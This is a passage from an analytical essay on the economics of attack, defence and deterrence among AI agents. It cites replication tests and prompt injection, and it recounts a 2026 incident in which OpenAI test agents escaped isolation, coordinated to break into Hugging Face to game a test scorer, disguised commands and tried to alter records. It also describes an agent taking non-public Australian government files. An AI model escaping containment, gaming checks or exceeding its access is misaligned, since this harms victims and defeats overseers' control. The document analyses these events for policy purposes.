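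This change would hurt small owners most. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) notes that attackers prefer software with many users because each flaw yields many victims, even though obscure software is less well protected. If finding a flaw costs $50,000 and each victim is worth $10, an attack breaks even at 5,000 users. If language models cut the cost to $500, it breaks even at 50. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about tailored attacks, which used to be reserved for valuable targets because they required scarce human skill. Many owners have been secure only because robbing them was not worth anyone's time, and cheap attempts would remove that protection.

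Low-cost attacks are profitable only if some of them succeed. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested five agents on 22 real incidents involving smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often hold money. The agents had six hours for each incident, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The best agent had scored 61.1% on a set of curated tasks. The failures show that test scores can exaggerate what agents can do against complicated real systems, but they do not show that attacking would be unprofitable. If the attempts were independent, 110 failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate and $80 an attempt, an attacker would profit on average from any prize above roughly $3,000.

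Zhuo and colleagues also argue that unreliability would not necessarily keep criminals from using agents, because phishing kits were unreliable at first too and still made money.

### Copies on other people's machines

An attacker who installs a copy of an AI agent on a victim's machine pays neither to copy it nor to run it. Self-replication could therefore loosen the limit that compute places on fighting power.

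Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack*, from May 2026, describes tests in which models broke into other machines on a network and set up working copies of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, while two versions of Qwen, an open model, ranged from 6% to 33%. Opus and GPT-5.4 installed copies of Qwen, so the copies were less capable than the models that made them. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds that the target machines were vulnerable by design. The experts it consulted worried more about criminals automating familiar methods than about models spreading by themselves.

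Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports the researchers' concern that shutting down one infected computer would not stop an attack if copies were running elsewhere. As with other hijacked machines, copies multiply only if each produces more than one new copy. At an 81% success rate, a copy must attack just over one machine on average to produce a new copy, and at 6% it must attack about 17. Real machines would be harder to enter than those in the test, and many could not run a copy. The smaller Qwen model in the test ran on a data-centre graphics processor, which most office computers do not have.

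RepliBench, an earlier AISI test suite, covers each component task of replication separately. AISI does not claim that a model that can do every task could carry out the whole sequence.

### One contestant or many?

The effect of copying also depends on how many contestants the copies amount to. Suppose n contestants compete for a fixed prize V at m = 1, each acting for itself. Each spends V(n − 1)/n², so together they spend

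V(n − 1)/n.

Two contestants together spend 50% of the prize's value, four spend 75% and ten spend 90%, assuming that nobody sees what the others spend. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that total effort rises when contestants can observe earlier moves, so hidden arming saves resources in this kind of contest. For example, three contestants who move in turn spend 79%, more than four who move at once.

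In a production model, newcomers bring resources as well as claims. Hausken, in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, finds that an extra agent enlarges the total there, but in a rent-seeking model only divides a fixed prize among more claimants. In the basic production model at m = 1, however, total spending on arms rises by as much as the newcomers bring. Ten agents with 100 units each put 90 apiece into fighting and consume 100 between them, the same total as two agents would. A copied AI agent brings no resources unless someone gives it compute.

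At m = 1, one principal cannot gain merely by presenting its program as many, because ten copies spending 1 unit each have the same chance of winning as one copy spending 10. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) uses a contest of this kind to allocate computing work so that bidders gain nothing by bidding under several identities. At other values of m, the number of copies could matter if the formula counts each one separately. Against a single rival spending 10, the ten copies would win 76% of the time at m = 0.5, when luck plays a large part, and only 9% of the time at m = 2.

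The copies' loyalties matter more than their number. The results below are for ten copies, five from each of two programs, competing for a fixed prize. They follow from the model of groups in Garfinkel and Skaperdas, except for the last row, which treats each group as one contestant.

| How the copies behave | Share of the prize spent on fighting |
|---|---|
| Every copy competes for itself | 90% |
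| Two groups of five, and the winners fight over the prize among themselves | 82% |
| Two groups of five, and the winners share equally, but each copy pays for its own effort | 10% |
| Two groups of five, and each group acts as one | 50% |

Copies that share the prize but bear the burden of their own effort put little into fighting other groups, because each receives only a fifth of the gain from any extra effort. Copies that care only about their group do not hold back in this way. Perfect loyalty removes conflict within the group, but it also leads groups to put five times as much effort into fighting each other.

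Copies that serve one principal faithfully belong in the last row of the table. Copies that serve rival firms are on opposite sides, even though their weights are identical. Copies whose aims drift apart move towards the top.

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) shows how much the number of participants in an economy depends on its rules for copies. In its simulation, sixteen providers each had a route-planning program, which the experimenters copied once for free. Eight customers posted 64 tasks, of which only four could run at a time. When the rules made each copy an independent supplier, the economy had 40 participants. When the original owners licensed the copies, it had 24, plus temporary workers without accounts. When each copy became a successor that shared its original's obligations, it again had 40.

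All 64 tasks produced identical technical results under all three rule sets. Copying added no capacity because the four slots remained the bottleneck, and the rules alone determined who counted as a participant and who was paid. Nobody in the simulation could steal or fail, and Gurney and Morstatter say the simulation provides no evidence about incentives or efficiency. Legal scholars have begun to ask how the law should count agents that can be copied.

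### Shulman's superorganisms and Hanson's reply

The debate over whether copies would stay loyal began well before language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, which are programs that reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. He argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general.

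Shulman first argues that superorganisms would be more productive. A superorganism could save a worker's state at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, then delete the copy and give its compute to a fresh one. An emulation that wanted to go on living would resist deletion. In a competitive market, copying would continue until wages fell to the cost of running a copy, which is mostly the cost of compute. Even a modest gain in productivity would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

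Deletion would also preserve loyalty. The group could test a saved copy thoroughly, make any number of duplicates and replace each one before experience changed its values. In war, Shulman gives the example of a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation killing 90% of the attacker's own population. This would be a catastrophe for self-interested individuals, but for a superorganism it would be a loss of hardware, which it could rebuild from the spoils. Shulman suggests that this loyalty could also help keep the peace, since rival superorganisms could staff joint inspection teams with trusted copies and reset them regularly so that they carried no secrets home.

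In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson observes that evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain at scale. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge. A group could avoid this divergence by repeatedly resetting to one version, but it would lose much of its capacity to innovate. Even copies with identical values may not coordinate well.

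Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of Shulman's gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Copies would need property rights anyway, to protect them from copies of other emulations, and extending those rights within a family of copies would cost little more. He accepts that workers copied from one trained original would coordinate somewhat better, but sees no reason for this advantage to extend to a whole civilisation.

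The disagreement depends on how much copies drift and how much effort it takes to prevent that drift. Language-model agents fit Shulman's picture better than emulations do in one respect, since a model's weights usually stay fixed while its copies work. The copies differ in their instructions and in the records they accumulate, and an operator can erase those records. But doing so also discards what a copy has learned about a particular customer or target. To avoid starting again, the operator can pass the copy's notes to the next one, but any change in the first copy's aims may be passed on with them.

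## Can agents defend their digital assets?

In the basic model, the same arms guard an agent's own output and let it take its neighbour's, so an agent that arms only out of caution still threatens everyone around it. The fortifications in Grossman and Kim's model pose no such threat, because they can only protect.

Much of digital defence is fortification in this sense. An encryption key, a backup or a spending limit gives its owner no way into anyone else's system. A program that searches for flaws is harder to classify, since it can search the owner's server or a rival's. It counts as defence only if the owner repairs the flaws it finds.

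### When does it pay to keep raiders out?

This simplified model illustrates Grossman and Kim's idea. An owner holds assets worth V and cannot attack anyone. It first buys h units of defence, each for one unit of resources. A raider sees h, buys g units of attack at a fighting cost of c each, and takes the share θg/(h + θg) of the assets, where θ is offence effectiveness.

The raider keeps buying until the last unit of attack brings in exactly what it costs:

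Vθh / (h + θg)² = c.

Now let k = θ/c, which measures how much attack, weighed against defence, the raider gets for one unit of resources. (It has nothing to do with the k in the difference form.) Solving for the raider's choice gives h + θg = √(kVh), so the owner keeps the fraction

h / (h + θg) = √(h / (kV)).

This fraction reaches 1 when h = kV. At that level, even the first unit of attack would gain no more than it cost, so no raid occurs and further defence would be wasted.

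If the owner spends less than kV, the level of defence that deters all raids, it has √(Vh/k) − h left after paying for its defence h. This amount is highest at h = V/(4k). If k is above 1/2, V/(4k) is less than kV, so the owner spends V/(4k) and tolerates raids. It keeps V/(2k) of its assets, or V/(4k) after paying for defence. If k is at most 1/2, the owner gains from every extra unit of defence up to kV, so it spends kV, faces no raids and ends with (1 − k)V.

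| k | Owner spends on defence | Raider spends on attack | Raider takes | Owner ends with | Raider ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 75 | 12.5 | 56.25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 10.9 | 87.5 | 6.25 | 76.6 |

With V = 100, the owner spends 25 on defence whether k is 0.25 or 1. It keeps the other 75 when k is 0.25, but when k is 1 it loses half of its assets to the raider and ends with 25. An owner's security budget is therefore a poor guide to how secure the owner is, because a small budget may mean either that defence is cheap or that the owner has stopped trying to win.

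The two sides' combined holdings fall from 75 at k = 0.25 to a low of about 44 at k = 2/3, then recover to about 83 at k = 4. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* similarly finds that welfare among states is U-shaped in offensive advantage, because at intermediate levels deterrence needs heavy arming and any wars that break out are large. In the illustration, only an agent that raids about as often as it is raided would benefit from the recovery at high k. A pure owner gets poorer as k rises, and might decide not to produce the 100 at all.

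Deterrence works in this model because the raider sees the defence before choosing. If both sides chose at the same time, some raiding would always occur, since an owner that expected no raid would cut its defences to nothing. With simultaneous choices and k = 0.25, the owner would spend 16 on defence, lose 20 to raiding and end with 64. It ends with 11 more when it can show its defences in advance.

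The model also assumes that the assets are worth as much to the raider as to the owner. If the raider gains only a fraction T of what the owner loses, the condition for deterrence becomes kT ≤ 1/2. For stolen AI access sold at the steepest underground discount, T is about 0.03, so deterring thieves would be worthwhile for the owner even at a k of 16. Cryptocurrency keeps its value when stolen, so T is close to 1 and the original threshold applies.

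### Tolerating a poor raider

An owner may also tolerate raids because the raider is too poor to do much damage. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models two dynasties, one of which can prey on the other. While the predators have little wealth, their victims tolerate the losses. The predators grow richer from generation to generation and the victims' property becomes less secure, until one generation of victims chooses to build enough fortifications to stop the raids. Deterrence takes resources, so the generations that choose it accumulate productive capital more slowly than the ones just before them.

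The small model shows the same sequence. Suppose the owner starts every round with 100 units and k is 0.4, so full deterrence costs 40 and leaves the owner with 60. The raider starts with only 2 units and puts everything it takes into the next attack. In the first round the owner spends about 8 on defence, loses about 9 to the raider and ends with 83. In the second round the raider has 9 to spend, and the owner ends with 66. In the third round, tolerating the raider would leave the owner with only 52, so the owner chooses full deterrence.

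Waiting did not harm the owner in this example, because the resources needed for deterrence depend on k and V, and the raider's wealth affects neither. But an AI raider might use its loot to rent a better model or cheaper compute, which would raise k. Tolerating early raids could then push the owner past the threshold beyond which deterrence is no longer worthwhile.

### How strong are digital locks?

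Some digital defences, such as encryption, are much easier to mount than to defeat. They are exceptions to the common claim that attackers have the advantage on computer networks, which in the model means a high θ. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A raider that tried a billion billion keys every second would need around eleven trillion years to try them all, while encrypting the data takes the owner very little computation.

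Raiders get around such a lock by stealing the key or tricking whoever holds it. Agents built on language models can be tricked in a new way. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads documents and uses tools for its user. A document can contain instructions meant to redirect the assistant, so the assistant is exposed to attack even when the user's request is harmless.

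Other defences limit the damage from a successful break-in. Backups let an owner restore files that an intruder has deleted or locked, but they don't help once someone has copied a secret. Access control limits what an intruder can reach from any one account. Isolation removes entry points altogether, but it also prevents an agent from selling anything through an outside connection.

How strongly these measures protect an asset depends on how they are arranged. If a system has 100 entry points and each blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker that tries each one once has a 63% chance of getting through at least one. If the attacker must pass five barriers in a row, each of which stops only half of all attempts, it succeeds about 3% of the time. Both figures assume that the defenses fail independently, but barriers that run the same flawed software may all fail at once.

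A single fix to shared software also protects every user who installs it, but the flaw exposes all of them until they do.

Defence also depends on which agents can connect to each other. In the simulations of *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, agents may attack, defend, do both or do neither, and they tend to copy others who are earning more. Attackers and defenders coexist when every agent can meet every other. When each agent meets only its four nearest neighbours on a grid, defenders form clusters, and secure behaviour prevails across a much wider range of costs and benefits. An agent on the open internet is closer to the first case, unless its owner restricts who can connect to it.

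### What happens as both sides spend more?

Under the ratio form, doubling both attack and defence does not change the outcome. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that real conflicts behave differently. For example, a country that walls off only half of its border gets little protection, because the attacker goes through the gap. If the length of the wall and the size of the attacker's army both double, the gap closes and the country is better protected.

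Their model of software attacks works in the same way. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, at random and independently of each other. The number of flaws that the attacker can use, because the defender has missed them, is on average

A × (N − D) / N,

as long as neither side has found everything. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. Growing investment helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

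Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort from both sides. If most software is still on the low part of the curve, automated discovery will help attackers first. Defenders will catch up only once their tools find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe regard the short-run effect as ambiguous, because attackers and defenders using automated tools might find more of the same flaws than human experts do. If both sides put in equal effort and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have none left to exploit. That could happen if they rented the same model at the same time. An attacker with a better model, or earlier access, would still find flaws the defender had not found.

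Majumdar and Chavan prove a related result about how long repair takes. Suppose a system has N flaws, each round of testing has a probability of at least ε of finding any given unrepaired flaw, and every repair works and stays in place. Then the chance that any flaw remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 flaws and ε at 1%, about 1,150 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none is left. Doubling the number of flaws adds only about 70 rounds.

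Defense is also easier when one repair fixes a whole family of related flaws. If each round of testing picks one of 1,000 flaws at random, fixing all of them one by one takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the flaws fall into 50 equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 225 rounds.

These guarantees apply only to a system that stays the same size. If new features keep adding flaws, each flaw still gets repaired eventually, but another may be open at any given moment. The guarantees also require repairs to stay in place, which is hard to ensure for AI agents because further training can undo a model's earlier safeguards.

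### Faster repair and shared warnings

Recent models disagree about how well a defender can do against an attacker that adapts. In Majumdar and Chavan's version, the defender pays for two things, finding flaws before an attacker does and ejecting an intruder quickly. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. Attack stops paying once

(discovery rate) × (repair rate) ≥ v × r / a,

where v is what the attacker gains per unit of time inside the system, r is how fast it searches per unit of effort and a is the cost of that effort. An owner that ejects intruders twice as fast can deter them with half the discovery. With the repair rate fixed and the owner's loss equal to the attacker's gain, their condition for deterrence to be worth its price reduces to the k = 1/2 threshold above, if a unit of defence costs one unit and the owner starts with almost none.

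Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments suggest that defenders should shift their priority from discovery to faster repair when attacks become cheap. At the lowest attack cost in one set of runs, the best plan spent nothing extra on discovery and more than doubled the speed of repair. The defender's total cost, including losses, was 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender that could invest only in discovery. They chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks.

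This advice works better for hijacked processors than for coins or model weights. Quick repair reduces what the thief gains from a hijacked processor, but coins and model weights are usually stolen before the owner can react.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, is less optimistic about defensive spending. In this model, an attacker's investment in AI both strengthens attacks and wears down existing defences, for example when the AI learns to evade a particular detector. Defensive spending therefore gives the attacker more to wear down, and so more reason to invest. Bono accepts that defenders can use AI to attack their own systems first, but argues that this only reduces the problem. Defenders have to fix each weakness they find without disrupting the system, a constraint attackers don't face.

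Bono measures the balance by comparing how much the next unit of AI investment on each side changes the chance of a break-in. Before either side has invested, and with N similar entry points, the ratio of the attacker's effect to the defender's is

R = b × N^ρ / (1 + γ(N − 1)).

Here b is the ratio with a single entry point. The exponent ρ ranges from 0, if the capacity to process warnings grows in proportion to the number of entry points, to 1, if a fixed capacity must be divided among them. The parameter γ, which also ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much a warning at one entry point helps detection at the others. An R above 1 favours the attacker.

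With b = 0.5, ten entry points and ρ = 1, R is 5 if warnings are never shared between entry points, 0.91 with partial sharing (γ = 0.5), and 0.5 with full sharing, the same as for a single entry point. Bono suggests that ρ is close to 1 when human analysts are the bottleneck and lower when the work is automated. Software defenders might therefore gain a lot, since one could watch each entry point. But they would still share a compute budget, and if that budget is fixed, ρ stays near 1.

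Owners could also warn each other. Bono argues that they will share too few warnings, because each bears the burden of sharing while everybody benefits, and will spend too much on private defences that send raiders to somebody else. This is an economic argument that Bono does not derive from the formal model, which has a single defender. When an attacker compromises a software supplier, the break-in reaches the supplier's customers automatically, so shared warnings can help only against what the attacker does next.

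### Owners who do not keep up

All of these models assume that the owner responds to the threat. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that a large share of organisations do not. These "trailing-edge organisations" rely on old software, understaff their security teams and are slow to install security updates. The paper cites UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

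Murphy and Stone think this neglect was often a sensible gamble while attacks were expensive, and many firms increased their security spending only after an attack had succeeded. Neglecting security becomes a bad gamble when attacks are cheap to attempt.

In the small model, an owner facing a raider with k = 0.01 needs to spend only 1% of its assets on defence to be left alone. If the raider's fighting cost falls to a tenth of its old level, k rises to 0.1. The owner can still be left alone by raising its defence spending to 10%, and it keeps the other 90%. If it keeps spending only 1%, it loses 68% of its assets.

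The same neglect weakens Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run optimism. In their example with ten flaws, if the attacker finds eight instead of two while the defender stays at two, the number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 6.4, and the later decline they expect never happens. A firm run by software agents might avoid the problem, because agents could install repairs within minutes. But many agents will work inside existing organisations and inherit their old systems and approval procedures. Murphy and Stone note that firms also benefit when a large supplier improves its software. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite and had it repaired before the affected version was released.

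### Contracts that hold money

Assets held in smart contracts are unusually hard to defend. Anyone can read the code of many contracts, the money moves automatically, and transfers normally can't be reversed. The thief gets the full value, so T is close to 1, and quick repair after a theft doesn't help. Trading bots already compete to capture any profit they find in pending transactions.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, estimated when it pays to have an AI agent search smart contracts for flaws. If one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, an attacker breaks even when a successful theft is worth about $6,000, while a defender breaks even when about $60,000 is at risk. This tenfold gap would follow if both sides spent about $6 on each contract, the thief kept everything it took, and a defender who reported a flaw received a tenth of the money at risk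 as a reward.

On that reading, the attacker's advantage comes mostly from the way outside defenders are paid. An owner that searches its own contract stands to save the whole sum, so it should also break even at $6,000. It can also search the code before publishing it, and so before any raider can. But the owner has to find every flaw, because a raider needs only one.

*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test on 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. In simulation, GPT-5 found two new flaws that would have yielded $3,694, and the search cost $3,476. On average, searching a contract cost about $1.22 and would have yielded $1.30. At that margin, neither an attacker nor the owner of an average contract would have gained much by paying for the search. For a contract holding a million dollars, the same search would be well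 worth its cost to either of them.

In 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which separately scores how well models find, repair and exploit flaws in contracts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in just over 70% of the exploitation tasks, compared with about a third for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Models did less well at finding all the flaws and at repairing them without breaking the contract, which favours raiders if the difference lasts. Real incidents have proved harder than curated tasks, as the 110 attempts without a profit showed, but stronger models have since appeared and break-even values have probably fallen.

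Owners can improve these odds without getting better at finding flaws. Raiders have less reason to search a contract that holds less money, and a delay on large withdrawals gives the owner time to notice a theft and cancel it. Speed of response then matters again, much as it does for hijacked processors.

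## What happens when raids are faster than retaliation?

Defence stops a raid or makes it less profitable. Deterrence, in the usual military sense, leaves the raid possible and relies on the threat of punishment afterwards. Grossman and Kim's fortifications discourage raiders without punishing anyone, because a raider can see in advance that an attack would be unprofitable. Unlike fortification, punishment requires the victim to identify the attacker and be able to hurt it.

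### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a raid is worth g to the raider, and the victim identifies the raider correctly with probability q and then imposes a penalty F. A raider that cares only about its expected payoff stays away if

qF ≥ g.

If g is 10 and q is 0.5, F has to be at least 20. A disposable account holding 1 cannot cover that. Even if the victim always identified the account, the threat of emptying it would deter only raids worth 1 or less. To deter larger raids, the penalty has to fall on the principal behind the account, which is a matter for liability law.

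Defence and punishment can partly replace each other. If the victim blocks 60% of raids and punishes failed attempts as well as successful ones, a raid is worth only 4 on average and a penalty of 8 is enough to deter it.

Faster raids raise g. Suppose an owner holds 100 and a raider removes 10 an hour until someone stops it. If the owner responds after one hour, the raider gets 10, and a penalty of 20 deters it. If the owner responds after five hours, the raider gets 50, and the penalty has to be 100. A software raider that removes 100 an hour would take everything in the first hour, so the penalty would have to be 200. To limit the raider's gain to 10, the owner would have to respond within six minutes.

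A slow response also gives the raider time to disappear. An agent created for one task may have stopped running before the victim identifies it, and its principal may have closed the account it used.

### How long identification took in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face gives the best-documented measure of this delay. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report on the incident.

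| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by test agents; staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
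| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. Many of the agents had stopped running on 12 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, working with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. By the time Hugging Face knew whose agents they were, it could punish the company but little else.

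The agents moved much faster than the people investigating them. METR counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent found a way to get files from Hugging Face's servers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that hundreds of others were using this method within hours.

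Much of the delay came from deciding what the alerts meant, since OpenAI's monitoring had produced them two weeks before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the underlying behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier.

Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said the many simultaneous attempts quickly showed that the company was not facing an ordinary human attack, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. But knowing that software was responsible was not enough to identify whose it was. The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first used to analyse the attack refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. SMARTmania's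 *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that the company switched to an open Chinese model, running on its own machines, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

The Australian government waited much longer for an answer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed files of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which handles the country's public health insurance figures, and the government learned of it twelve weeks later, on 10 September. According to SMARTmania, an experimental model in training was asked to find out how much public money the state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not find the figures, it gained non-public access and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says that it did not reach patient records.

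OpenAI apologised on 28 September and accepted that it should have shared its first findings with the authorities sooner. The raider's principal had therefore begun to learn what had happened before the twelve weeks were over. While only the principal knows, the victim's q is close to zero, however good the evidence is.

How often this happens is disputed. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. If the numbers are right and only the publicly reported cases led to a penalty, q would be about one third and F would have to be about three times g. CBS News' *California AG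 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### What the agents stood to gain or lose

METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early accounts described a search for test answers instead. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were looking through datasets for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI's technical report also describes agents trying to find solutions online.

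Some of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the passing answer to any task, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. So they looked for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. Greenblatt reports that the agents most often gave this as their reason for joining in their written reasoning, although some wanted specific solutions or login details.

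METR's evidence is unusually direct because it includes about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But the investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

On either account, the agents stood to gain a pass in a test. A fine would not have deterred them unless training or instructions had made them care about OpenAI's money. Threatening to shut them down might not have worked either. Greenblatt describes agents that deliberately ended their own runs to send the others information about the scorer. METR found that some agents that took such risks already expected to fail their own tasks, so they had little to lose.

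OpenAI did not want the raid, so a penalty on the company would instead work by giving it a reason to contain its agents better. Suppose better containment costs 3 and cuts the chance of a raid from 30% to 10%. The principal pays for it if q × F × 0.2 is at least 3, so with q at 0.5, F has to be at least 30. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, along with other remedies, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Unless the court counts very many violations, those fines alone would be a weak incentive for a company of OpenAI's size.

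### The traces that software leaves

Software often leaves better evidence than a human raider. OpenAI recognised its own agents because the same login details turned up in its files and in Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI machine and an outside account that the agents used. Once the companies compared their records, they saw the connection in less than a day.

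Agents can tamper with this evidence. In about 7% of the records that METR examined, agents had made one command look like another, though only in small tests. Agents also tried to change records afterward, but Greenblatt did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts.

Both companies kept records and were willing to compare them. A principal that wanted the raid could delete its logs or work through stolen accounts. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used exposed login details belonging to real users, so some of the first traces pointed to innocent people. A raider using a popular model is also harder to identify, because knowing which model was used doesn't show which of its many users was responsible. Identifiers tied to each agent's principal would help trace a raid to its source.

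Finding out why agents attacked takes longer than finding out who they belonged to. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

### When the victim is unsure who attacked

The condition qF ≥ g treats q as a fixed number. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that q depends on what the other potential attackers do.

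Their model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees a signal and decides whom, if anyone, to punish. The signal may miss a real attack, indicate an attack that never happened or point to the wrong party. Each attacker knows its own gain from attacking, measured relative to its loss from being punished.

An attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the increase in its expected punishment, so punishing innocent agents weakens deterrence. If the defender punishes an agent 50% of the time when it is guilty and 20% of the time when it is innocent, raiding raises its risk of punishment by only 30 percentage points. To deter a raid worth 10, the punishment F then has to be at least 33.3, rather than the 20 that would be enough if the defender never punished innocent agents.

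The defender gains y from punishing a suspect, minus 1 if the suspect is innocent. It therefore punishes only if it thinks the probability of guilt is at least 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it must be at least 75% sure.

One aggressive attacker can encourage others to attack. Suppose two potential attackers, A and B, have equally many opportunities to attack and each use half of them. The defender detects every attack, but its evidence points to the wrong attacker 20% of the time. When the evidence points to B, the defender can be 80% sure that B is guilty, and it punishes B. If A starts attacking at every opportunity, more of the evidence that points to B comes from A's attacks, and the defender's confidence falls to 67%. It then stops punishing B, although B's behaviour and the quality of the evidence haven't changed.

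B can now attack more often, but only up to a point, because more frequent attacks make evidence against B more convincing again. Once B uses 75% of its opportunities, the defender is back to 75% confidence and is willing to punish again. Suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others, which is why Baliga and colleagues find only one equilibrium, whereas models of crime waves often have several.

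A defender that watches only its most dangerous rival makes it easier for other attackers to have their attacks blamed on that rival. Baliga and colleagues cite Russia's military intelligence agency, which used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Their model predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate parties that are already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify.

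Better detection can lead to more attacks. In one of their hypothetical examples, Iran punishes an attack only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks but attributes the rest correctly. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough to punish attacks that look Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran too unsure to punish attacks that look Israeli, and both countries end up attacking at every opportunity.

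A more precise clue can also backfire. Suppose the United States learns to recognise code that only North Korea uses. When that code is missing, American investigators are more inclined to suspect a false alarm and less willing to respond. In the paper's numerical example, the attack rate rises from 25% to 33%. Identifiers for AI agents could have the same effect if victims came to dismiss raids without them. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks without making it harder to tell who committed them.

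### Striking first out of fear

Speed can also lead to a fight between agents who would both prefer peace. In the earlier example of two equally armed agents, peace gives each of them 50. A fight leaves 80 for the winner, so each agent gets 40 on average if both strike at once. An agent that strikes first has an advantage, because it can disable some of its rival's systems before the rival responds.

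If the first striker wins 60% of the time, it expects 48, which is less than the 50 it would get from peace. An agent that is sure its rival will wait therefore waits too. But if the rival strikes first, the agent that waited expects only 32, when striking as well would have given it 40. Let f be the probability that an agent assigns to an attack by its rival, and let the first striker's chance of winning be 0.5 + e. Striking is then the better choice if

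f > 1 − 8e.

| First striker's chance of winning | An agent strikes if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% (never) |
| 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 62.5% | 0% |

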